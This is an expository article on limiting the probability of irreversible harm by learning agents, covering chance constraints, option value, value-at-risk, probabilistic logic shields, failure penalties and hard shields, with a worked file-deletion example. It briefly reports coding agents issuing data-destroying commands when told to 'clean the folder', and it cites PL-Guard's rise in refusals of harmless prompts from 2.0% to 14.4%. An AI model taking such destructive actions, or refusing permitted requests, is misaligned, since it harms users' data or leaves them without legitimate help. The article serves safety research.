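# Risk budgets for irreversible actions: soft suppression, hard shields and chance constraints

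## Irreversible actions and limits on their probability

A risk budget is an upper limit on the total probability that an agent does unrecoverable harm over a whole task, over a period, or across a group of agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions one after another, such as a program that deletes old files, a system that pays invoices, or the guidance computer of a landing spacecraft. An agent can usually repair its mistakes, but a few actions can't be undone, and some of these carry a small chance of serious damage. Keeping that chance low without stopping useful work is an old problem in operations research (the mathematics of planning) and a newer one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. Finance and environmental economics have studied closely related problems.

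### Runs, policies and failures

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and a new state s′ follows with a probability P(s′ given s, a) that depends only on that state and action. The step also yields a reward r(s, a). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) completes the model with the length of the run H, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A designer with no safety concerns looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

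Safety enters through a set F of failure states. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses the term "error states" for terminal states in which the agent's control ends with damage or injury to itself, to the learning system or to something outside. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if the process never leaves it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy as the probability of entering an error state while following it. Over a run of H steps, this gives the whole-run risk:

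R(π) = P(s is in F at some step from 0 to H, when the agent follows π)

An agent can keep running after some failures, as when a program destroys the only copy of a contract and goes on tidying the folder. To record such failures, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, add a binary variable b to the state. It starts at 1, drops to 0 the first time the run leaves the safe states, and stays at 0. The risk for the whole run is then the probability that b equals 0 at the end.

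### Losing the way back

An action is irreversible if the agent cannot, or almost certainly cannot, return afterward to the states it could reach before. Most algorithms that learn by exploring assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other, so no action is irreversible. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that most physical systems break this assumption. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover on its own after a crash.

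Demanding a certain return would be too strict, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system. Moldovan and Abbeel ask instead for a return with a stated probability. Fix a home state s₀ and suppose that an operator recalls the agent at a random time T. An outward policy π₁ is δ-safe if there exists a return policy π₂ such that

P(the agent reaches s₀ again, following π₁ until T and π₂ from then on) ≥ δ

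The probability averages over both chance events in the world and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The model represents this uncertainty as a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition rules. Under a 0.99-safe policy, the helicopter can land safely with probability 99% whenever the operator decides to end the flight.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies, although a list of safe states or actions would be simpler, and they use a counterexample to show why. Two policies take the same first action in the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps choosing a third action and ends, with probability 1, in a state with no exit. The shared first action is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in itself, which is a problem for any filter that judges actions one at a time. Two further counterexamples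 concern uncertainty. In the first, every world the agent considers possible has a way back, but half of them have it by one route and the rest by another, so an agent that does not know which world it is in cannot rely on either route. The second shows that a policy can look safe under the average of the possible transition rules but be unsafe under the agent's full belief over those rules.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can always settle the question in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the transition rules. When the rules are known, standard methods such as linear programming can find the best return policy and then the best outward policy. When they are uncertain, Moldovan and Abbeel plan with the average rules and subtract a correction that grows with the uncertainty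 of each transition. Every policy that passes this stricter test is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail it, so the agent may explore less than it safely could. In their experiments, which included exploring simulated Martian terrain, the method still explored better than classical algorithms that ignore safety.

Being able to return is a different requirement from avoiding harm, though. Permanently deleting a file makes it impossible to return to a state in which that file exists, but deleting a duplicate harms nobody. If the home state included every file on the disk, a δ-safe policy could not delete anything. To set a limit on failure, a designer instead starts by deciding which losses count as harm.

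### Why an expected-value maximiser should hesitate

Even an agent that only maximises expected value has a reason to hold back from irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, introduced the idea that keeping an option open has value in itself when more information is coming. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, illustrates this with land that can be developed now or later, but never restored. An owner who waits learns the true benefits before choosing, so the choice is worth E[max(preserve, develop)] in the second period. An owner who ignores the coming information can only take the better of two averages, max(E[preserve], E[develop]). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value.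 Suppose that wiping an old server gains 1 unit, but that with 5% probability somebody turns out to need the data, at a loss of 15. Wiping it today has an expected value of 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.25, which is better than never wiping it. If waiting a week will reveal whether anybody needs the data, waiting is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The option value is therefore 0.70, and waiting is better unless the delay itself loses more than 0.70 units.

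Quasi-option value disappears when there is nothing left to learn, and sometimes waiting is itself irreversible. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual of cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming to continue. The chapter also cites work on Costa Rican forests in which option value existed but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Henry predicted that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today, and economists have argued over how general this "irreversibility effect" is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but fails for decision makers who are sufficiently unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction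 in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* and found strong support for it.

Option value makes an irreversible action less attractive, but it does not limit the probability of disaster. An expected-value maximiser will still act if the gain is large enough or no new information is expected, so limiting that probability requires a separate rule.

### The deletion agent

The possible rules are easier to compare with an example in which an agent receives 100 requests to clear files. It can meet each request by permanent deletion, which gains 1 but risks failure, or by archiving, which gains 0 and carries no risk. Failure means that the file was needed and no copy survives. Deletion has a failure probability of 0.1% for each of 80 routine requests and 2% for each of the other 20, which are doubtful. The agent knows these probabilities exactly, and the failures are independent.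 The owner sets a risk budget of 10% for the whole run.

Independent risks combine by multiplication. The run stays free of failure only if every single deletion does, so the probability of a clean run is the product of the separate probabilities of success:

whole-run risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the agent deletes everything, this comes to 1 − 0.999^80 × 0.98^20 ≈ 38.4%, nearly four times the budget. The routine deletions alone would give 7.7%, and the doubtful ones alone 33.2%. Archiving everything would avoid the risk but gain nothing.

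This figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If all the failures shared one cause, such as a broken backup system, the same individual probabilities could give a whole-run risk as low as 2%, provided the routine failures occurred only in runs where every doubtful deletion also failed. If no two failures could happen in the same run, the risk would be the sum of the individual probabilities, 48%.

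### Four kinds of limit

A designer can state a limit on failure in at least four ways. In the table, p(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s causes a failure, and c(s, a) is a cost that represents harm.

| Limit | In symbols | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each action's risk | p(s, a) ≤ τ for every action taken | the danger of a single action |
| Joint chance constraint | P(at least one failure in the run) ≤ ε | the whole-run risk |
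| Cap on expected cumulative cost | E[sum of γᵗ c(s, a) over the run] ≤ d | the average amount of harm |
| Penalty with no cap | maximise E[total reward] − λ E[total cost] | the price of harm |

The cap on each action is the easiest to check, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the run. With τ = 1%, the deletion agent deletes the routine files and archives the doubtful ones, for a total risk of 7.7%. With τ = 2%, the cap allows all 100 deletions and the total risk is 38.4%. No single deletion exceeds the cap, but the risk adds up over the run. Wachi and colleagues also describe a looser version, which caps the expected cost at each step, averaged over the states the agent might be in under the policy. This allows a policy to take a very dangerous action in a rare state if the common states are safe enough to keep the average under the cap.

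A joint chance constraint applies to the run as a whole. The idea dates from Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, who presented it as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first such problem to an article by Charnes and co-authors from the year before. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), Charnes and Cooper describe the method plainly as one that permits violations of a constraint up to specified probability limits. The modern form asks for the decision x with the lowest cost such that

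P(f₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0, …, fₘ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

where ξ stands for everything random and each inequality fᵢ ≤ 0 is one safety requirement, for instance "no failure at step i". The constraint is joint because a single probability covers all m requirements together. Individual chance constraints give each requirement its own limit εᵢ. They are easier to handle, and a planner can guarantee the joint version by keeping the sum of the εᵢ within ε, a step that rests on Boole's inequality.

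Much of reinforcement learning uses the third form, the cap on expected cumulative cost, largely because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both. The cap coincides with the joint chance constraint in one special case, where the cost is undiscounted and equals 1 on first entering a failure state and 0 at every other time. The total cost of a run is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki use this cost to express their definition of risk in the cumulative framework.

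Outside that case, the expected number of failures can differ from the probability of at least one failure during a run. Suppose one policy causes 50 failures in 1% of its runs and none in the rest, while another causes exactly one failure in half of its runs and none in the rest. Both average 0.5 failures per run, so a cap on the expected number cannot distinguish them, even though their whole-run risks are 1% and 50%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They write that a requirement such as "the probability of a collision during the episode stays below this threshold" is natural for many tasks and is not equivalent to a cap on expected cumulative cost, although such a cap can imply the requirement if the cost is chosen suitably.

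Whether a cap on expected cost is stricter than a cap on the probability of failure depends on how failures are weighted. If every failure counts at full weight, the expected count is never below the probability of at least one failure. For example, deleting everything gives an expected 0.48 failures and a whole-run risk of 38.4%. Capping the expected count at 0.1 therefore keeps the risk at or below 10%. Discounting can reverse the order. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 has a weight of only about 0.37, so a cap of 0.1 would allow a 27% chance of failure at that step. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the cumulative constraint as more lenient and derives bounds showing that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

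A penalty does not strictly limit the probability of failure. The designer sets a penalty λ for each failure, and the resulting risk depends on which actions are still worth taking. For the deletion agent, a deletion with failure probability p is worth 1 − λp, so a doubtful deletion is worth making when λ is below 50 and a routine one when λ is below 1,000. As λ rises past these two thresholds, the whole-run risk falls from 38.4% to 7.7% and then to zero. Intermediate risks are possible only at the thresholds, where the agent is indifferent, so a risk of exactly 10% is possible only at λ = 50.

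Penalties and caps are still closely related, because planners often solve a capped problem by trying different penalty weights λ until the resulting policy meets the cap. Schmid and colleagues do this for joint chance constraints by repeatedly halving the range that must contain the right λ. Since a small change in λ can make the policy's risk jump from one side of the limit to the other, they choose randomly at the start of the run between two fixed policies, one on each side. The penalty is used to compute the solution, while ε still sets how much risk is acceptable.

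### The budget as a quantile

In finance the same constraint has another name. The value-at-risk of a loss L at confidence level α is the smallest amount z such that L stays at or below z with probability at least α. It is a quantile of the distribution of losses. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, set out the equivalence in one line:

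P(L > z) ≤ 1 − α exactly when VaR_α(L) ≤ z

If L stays at or below z with probability at least α, then z qualifies, so the smallest qualifying amount is at most z. Conversely, if the smallest qualifying amount is at most z, then z also qualifies, because raising the amount cannot lower the probability that L stays at or below it. For the deletion agent, let L be the number of failures. A whole-run budget of 10% then requires the 90% quantile of L to be zero. Routine deletions alone meet this condition, but deleting everything raises the quantile to 1.

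Value-at-risk is a quantile, so it does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are. In the routine-only plan, about one run in thirteen contains a failure, and the value-at-risk is zero whether that failure loses an afternoon's work or destroys the whole company. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of traders who sell certain options without cover. These traders usually collect the premium and lose nothing, and value-at-risk misses the rare enormous loss.

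Conditional value-at-risk fixes this by averaging over the tail. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it as the expected loss given that the loss exceeds the value-at-risk, which is roughly the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. It is never below the value-at-risk at the same confidence level. When losses are discrete, as with a count of failures, the average includes just enough of the cases at the value-at-risk to make up the worst 1 − α. In the routine-only plan, the worst 10% of runs contain all the runs with failures and a few without. The expected number of failures over all runs is 0.08, so the average within that tenth is 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8. If each failure counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the conditional value-at-risk would rise to 800 while the value-at-risk stayed at zero.

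Conditional value-at-risk adds little when the harm can only be one size. If the loss is 1 when anything fails and 0 otherwise, the measure equals the whole-run risk divided by 1 − α, up to a maximum of 1. It is useful only when failures differ in size and somebody can estimate the sizes of rare losses. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that a poor model of the tail can make it quite misleading, whereas value-at-risk is more stable because it ignores the extremes.

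Designers build limits like these into agents in several ways. Soft suppression lowers the probability of choosing an action in proportion to its danger, without forbidding any action. A hard shield blocks every action whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold. Chance-constrained planning looks for the best policy whose total risk over the whole run stays within the budget. A shield can also track the risk taken so far and block any action whose risk exceeds the remaining budget.

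## The case for suppressing risky actions in proportion to their danger

The main example of soft suppression is the probabilistic logic shield, which Yang, Marra and colleagues designed for agents that learn from images and imperfect sensors (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, 2023). They object to shields that sort actions into safe and unsafe, because danger is a matter of degree and noisy sensors leave it uncertain. Their shield shifts probability in the agent's existing policy from riskier actions to safer ones.

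### Conditioning a policy on safety

The starting point is a base policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in state s before any shielding. A separate safety model supplies P(safe | s, a), the probability that the next step is safe if the agent takes action a. Averaging over the base policy gives the probability that the agent's next step is safe:

P_π(safe | s) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a)

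Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the agent took action a, given that the step turned out to be safe:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Under the shielded agent's policy, π⁺, each action's probability is its probability under the base policy times its probability of being safe, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Actions would occur with these same frequencies if someone ran the base policy many times from the same state and kept only the runs in which the next step was safe.

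The safety model is a short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. Neural networks estimate the probability of each fact, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", from sensor data. Hand-written rules specify which combinations of facts and actions cause harm. In effect, ProbLog calculates the probability of every combination of true and false facts, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the step is safe.

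One small program in the paper describes an agent that can do nothing, move left or move right. The sensors give an 80% probability of a ghost on the left and 10% on the right, and moving into a ghost causes a crash. The reweighting works out as follows:

| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
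| Move left | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Move right | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, so the base policy is safe half the time. The shielded policy is safe 77.2% of the time, although it still moves towards the likely ghost in about a quarter of cases.

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes the next step less safe. If P is the safety probability of an action drawn from the base policy, then the base policy's safety is the average E[P], and the reweighted policy's is E[P²] / E[P]. The improvement equals the variance of P divided by its mean, which is never negative. It is large when the actions differ widely in danger, as with the ghosts, and close to zero when all of them are fairly safe.

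### Advantages over rejecting actions

A shield that forbids dangerous actions can leave the agent with no permitted action. Reweighting actions by their risk still produces a valid policy then, as long as the base policy gives some probability to at least one action that is not certain to be unsafe. If no perfectly safe policy exists, Yang and colleagues aim for one that is as safe as possible.

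Reweighting also uses sensor probabilities without rounding them. The rejection-based shields in the paper's comparison need each fact to be true or false, so they must round. In one of the paper's examples, sensors give a 60% probability of fire in one neighbouring cell and 40% in another. Rounding turns these into certain fire and no fire, so the agent may freely enter a cell that has a 40% chance of being on fire.

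The third advantage is that a learning algorithm can improve the shielded policy directly. The reweighting formula is differentiable, so a small change in the base policy produces a small, computable change in the shielded policy. With a rejection-based shield, the agent proposes actions until the shield accepts one, but the usual learning rule updates the base policy as if the accepted action had come straight from it. This mismatch can prevent the agent from finding the best policy even when its safety information is perfect. Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. The program also rates every available action, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

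They add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which penalises the learner whenever the shielded policy remains risky. They do this because unsafe actions can still get through an uncertain shield, and training may encourage those actions if they earn high rewards.

### Results against rejection-based shields

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, each with two configurations. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid that contains stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent has to complete a lap without driving on the grass.

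They compared their agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm used here without a safety mechanism, and with VSRL, which uses a rejection-based shield. They also built ε-VSRL, a variant that accepts any action with a small probability ε. The noisy sensors were neural networks with over 99% accuracy, and each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

With noisy sensors, they report 51.3% fewer violations than PPO, 24.5% fewer than VSRL and 13.5% fewer than ε-VSRL, with somewhat higher returns. Their detailed results suggest that these figures are closer to percentage points on a normalised scale than to relative reductions. Averaging the six configurations with noisy sensors gives:

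| Agent | Violations (0 to 1) | Return (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| VSRL, rejection | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| ε-VSRL, rejection with exceptions | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting with the safety loss | 0.33 | 0.68 |

Reweighting alone earned the highest return and caused fewer violations than strict rejection, but it was slightly less safe than rejection with occasional exceptions. Much of the full method's lead comes from the safety loss term. The term's weight has to be chosen carefully, because the highest setting tested raised average violations to 0.60 and cut the return to 0.30.

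Reweighting's advantage over strict rejection also varied by task. In the easier Stars configuration, VSRL had a violation score of zero even with noisy sensors, so reweighting could not improve on it. The gap was largest in Car Racing, where the sensors detected grass but not the car's momentum. VSRL caused more violations than PPO in that task, even with perfect sensors, because it relied completely on a safety model that left out momentum.

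### Tests and criticism since 2023

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the shields to games with several agents. They point out that the method makes the policy safer in expectation but does not guarantee safety at each step. They also found that results depend heavily on the hand-written rules. In a hunting game where "safe" meant cooperative, a weak set of rules led to about 13 joint hunts per episode and a stronger set to about 77. Experts must write these rules in advance, and evaluating them takes a lot of computation as the number of states and actions grows.

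A more serious problem is that the usual safety probability covers only the next step. In Pacman, Yang and colleagues found that looking three steps ahead instead of one cut normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.57. However, the compiled program grew from a size of 116 to 8,246. At four steps, it reached 373,676 and took 27 seconds to evaluate.

Two of the method's inventors returned to this problem with colleagues in November 2026, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026). They simulated a car that had to avoid pedestrians. At each step, the car had a 0.3 probability of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen. The one-step shield sensed only neighbouring cells and treated stopping as always safe, so a car beside a pedestrian could choose to stop and still roll forward.

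Their solution applies the same reweighting formula to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The agent learns from experience to estimate the probability that every step of a manoeuvre will be safe. Compared with the one-step shield, this reduced violations by 98% when the agent learned the estimates beforehand and by 75% when it learned them during training. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach its goal. These results come from a single simulator, but they suggest that the one-step shield's main weakness was that its safety probability covered only one step, since the reweighting formula did not change.

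*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a logic program, in this case to check a language model's replies. A language model estimates the probability of facts such as "the request is harmful", and ProbLog combines these estimates into the probability that a reply breaks a rule. On a benchmark of 450 prompts, the share of unsafe prompts that received harmful help fell from 22.0% to 0.5%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 2.0% to 14.4%. PL-Guard acts when a probability passes 0.5, so the results support reasoning with uncertain facts but do not test reweighting.

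### Fixed penalties on failure

A designer can also suppress risky actions through the reward, by subtracting a fixed penalty for each failure and letting the agent learn as usual. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest theoretical argument for this common practice. It covers deterministic systems in which the agent can avoid failure completely and in which failure, once unavoidable, arrives within a bounded time. For any such system, some finite penalty makes the optimal behaviour safe and as rewarding as any safe behaviour can be. Every larger penalty also works, so in theory the designer only has to choose one that is high enough.

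The required penalty can be very large for a short-sighted agent because it grows with 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure itself. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, this factor is about 194.

The guarantee no longer holds when the designer accepts some risk. In an example from the same paper, the best policy within the allowed risk takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of exactly 10 permits this, but that penalty makes every other frequency equally good, as with the deletion agent at a penalty of 50. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) found a similar limit in a simple patrol task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this.

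Penalties can also be hard to set in practice. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1.0 on two maps, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. On the larger map, the agent did not learn the task with any of them. On the smaller map, increasing the penalty tenfold only reduced violations from 112 to 99.

Many learning algorithms also give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of this bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus, every unsafe action keeps a positive probability, however large the penalty. A large enough penalty can push that probability below any chosen level in each state, but the penalty needed increases with the temperature. This limit applies to each choice separately and does not cap the risk of a whole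 run.

Developers of coding agents face this problem with real files. In its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data, and lists safety training as a mitigation. Such training can make destructive commands rarer, but does not by itself cap how often they occur.

A penalty discourages failure without limiting its probability, and reweighting doesn't set a limit on risk over the whole run either. The reweighting formula includes no risk limit ε and no term for the number of steps in the run. It depends only on the actions' relative safety probabilities, so if every available action had a 50% chance of causing a failure, it would leave the policy unchanged and the agent would take that risk.

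### Reweighting the deletion agent

Suppose the deletion agent's base policy deletes 90% of the time and archives otherwise, whatever the file. Archiving is always safe, and deleting a doubtful file is safe with probability 0.98. The new probability of deleting a doubtful file is

0.9 × 0.98 / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.882 / 0.982 ≈ 89.8%

For a routine file, the probability stays at 90.0% after rounding. Whole-run risk falls from about 35.3% to 35.2%, still more than three times the 10% budget. By the variance formula, the change is small because the two options' probabilities of being safe, 0.98 and 1, are almost equal. Reweighting works well against a ghost that is probably there, but irreversible actions often carry small risks that matter because the loss is large or the agent takes such actions often.

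A defender of soft suppression can reply that the formula needs a strength setting. Raising each safety probability to a power k before reweighting gives

π⁺(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a)ᵏ

The symbol ∝ means the products are again divided by their sum. When k is a whole number, this conditions the policy on the action being safe in k independent repetitions instead of one. To reduce doubtful deletions from 90% to 10%, the odds of deleting must fall from 9 to 1/9, so 0.98ᵏ must equal 1/81. This gives k = ln 81 / −ln 0.98 ≈ 218.

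| k | Routine files deleted | Doubtful files deleted | Expected deletions | Whole-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90 | 35.3% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90 | 35.2% |
| 100 | 89.1% | 54.4% | 82 | 25.2% |
| 218 | 87.9% | 9.9% | 72 | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 76.8% | almost 0% | 61 | 6.0% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | almost 0% | 5 | 0.5% |

With a suitable exponent, such as k = 218, soft suppression works as its advocates intend, because the agent still deletes most routine files but rarely deletes doubtful ones. As k grows further, the agent comes closer to always taking the safest action, which here means archiving every file and gaining nothing.

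Choosing the exponent k is much like choosing a penalty for failure. When an agent has a randomness bonus with temperature β, a failure penalty of λ multiplies the weight of an action with failure probability p by e^(−λp/β). For small p, the factor (1 − p)ᵏ is almost the same as e^(−kp), so k plays the role of λ/β.

The smallest whole-number exponent that brings the deletion agent within its 10% budget is k = 225, but only for this base policy and set of requests. If the base policy deleted 99% of the time instead of 90%, the same exponent would give a risk of 24.8%. With the original policy and 1,000 requests in the same proportions, the risk would be 65%.

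When a policy is trained through the shield, the learner can cancel the reweighting by making its base policy more extreme, as long as no action is certain to be unsafe. At k = 218, a base policy that deletes doubtful files about 99.9% of the time still deletes them 90% of the time after shielding. Training favours this shift if it rewards deletion and nothing penalises the danger. The safety loss pushes against it, so the final risk depends on the weight of that loss as well as on the exponent.

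## The case for blocking actions above a danger threshold

A hard shield sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero, whatever the policy prefers. Its supporters see this as its main advantage over a penalty or a reweighting, which a learner can outweigh by preferring a dangerous action strongly enough. The shield is also separate from the policy and usually simpler, so engineers can check it on its own even if the policy is a neural network that nobody fully understands. They can keep the same shield when they retrain or replace the policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned policies, describes shields as treating the policy as a black box and overriding it only when the system would otherwise violate its specification.

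### Shields from logical specifications

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this design into reinforcement learning. The designer writes the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment, which must include every possible outcome of each action but doesn't need their probabilities.

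An algorithm then turns the requirements and the model into a game. In each round, an opponent picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the run ever breaks a requirement. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the game inside this region.

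One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. Each time the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve can be closed, while nothing flows out. The game for this example has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

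A shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of permitted actions to choose from, or sit after the learner and replace any forbidden choice with a permitted one. The second arrangement works even with a policy that has finished training, but the shield has to stay on permanently because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

The first arrangement also avoids the mismatch that Yang and colleagues criticised in rejection-based shields, because the agent takes the action the learner chose. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such a shield produces a new Markov decision process with fewer actions. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore also converges on this one, provided the learner can observe the shield's internal state.

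They also prove that the shield never leaves the agent without a permitted action, since every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent inside that region. They further prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the model, taking that action would create some chance of a violation that no later choice could remove.

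In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine game and the water tank, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The guarantee depends on the model of the environment and no longer holds if something happens that the model ruled out.

The second property also has a drawback, because a logical shield blocks an action if there is any chance of an unavoidable violation, however small. Every deletion has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying a needed file, so the shield would make the deletion agent archive all 100 files and gain nothing.

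### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield for settings where some risk is unavoidable. They build it in four steps:

1. They watch how the other moving agents behave in small training environments, and use the counts to estimate the probability of each movement. Together with a map, these probabilities give a Markov decision process. It leaves out rewards, which do not affect safety. For one Pac-Man maze, this cuts the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹².
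2. For each action a in state s, a model checker (a program that computes probabilities from a formal model) finds val(s, a). This is the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next 10 steps if the agent takes action a now and makes the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. The smallest of these values is optval(s), the risk of the safest available action.
4. The shield permits action a only if δ × val(s, a) ≤ optval(s), where δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1.

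Suppose three actions have risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits risks up to twice the minimum, or 4%, so it blocks only the third action. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

The calculation covers a limited number of steps for two reasons. Over an unlimited run, the probability of failure is often 1 whatever the agent does, so the comparison would be useless. Errors in the estimated model also accumulate as the number of steps grows.

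The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. Blocking other actions does not change the lowest achievable risk in any state. Jansen and colleagues can therefore compute the shield separately for each state, store the results in a table and change δ while the agent is running. If the agent stops making progress, they temporarily lower δ to permit more actions.

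The values are optimistic, however, because they hold only if the agent makes the safest choices later. The shield does not force it to, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. They describe a more cautious version that calculates risk using the worst later choices and blocks every action whose risk is above a fixed threshold λ. This version can leave the agent with no permitted action.

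They tested the relative rule on Pac-Man, where the agent must collect every dot in a maze without being caught by a ghost. The results cover 300 training games for each maze:

| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
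| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, partly because Pac-Man lost 500 points with each capture. It improved the win rate much less when there were three or four ghosts, which could surround Pac-Man in ways that a 10-step calculation missed. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

In the second experiment, a robotic forklift collected packages in a simulated warehouse while other vehicles moved through narrow corridors. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. With no shield, the forklift completed 16% of its runs. Shielding two crossings raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight made little further difference. This is encouraging for blocking irreversible actions, which may also be a small share of an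 agent's decisions.

The relative rule works badly for the deletion agent. Archiving has a risk of zero, so optval is zero and the rule blocks every deletion for any δ above 0. In a state where the safest action has a 30% risk, the rule with δ = 0.5 would permit actions with a risk of up to 60%. The rule suits Pac-Man because nearly every move near a ghost carries some risk and the agent has to move anyway. A fixed threshold makes more sense when a safe but useless option is always available.

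### A 1% threshold for the deletion agent

With a 1% threshold, as the first section showed, the agent makes the 80 routine deletions and archives the 20 doubtful files. It gains 80 at a whole-run risk of 7.7%, within the 10% budget. Soft suppression with an exponent of 218 gave about 72 deletions at a risk of 10.4%. The threshold does better on both measures because it deletes none of the doubtful files and archives none of the routine ones.

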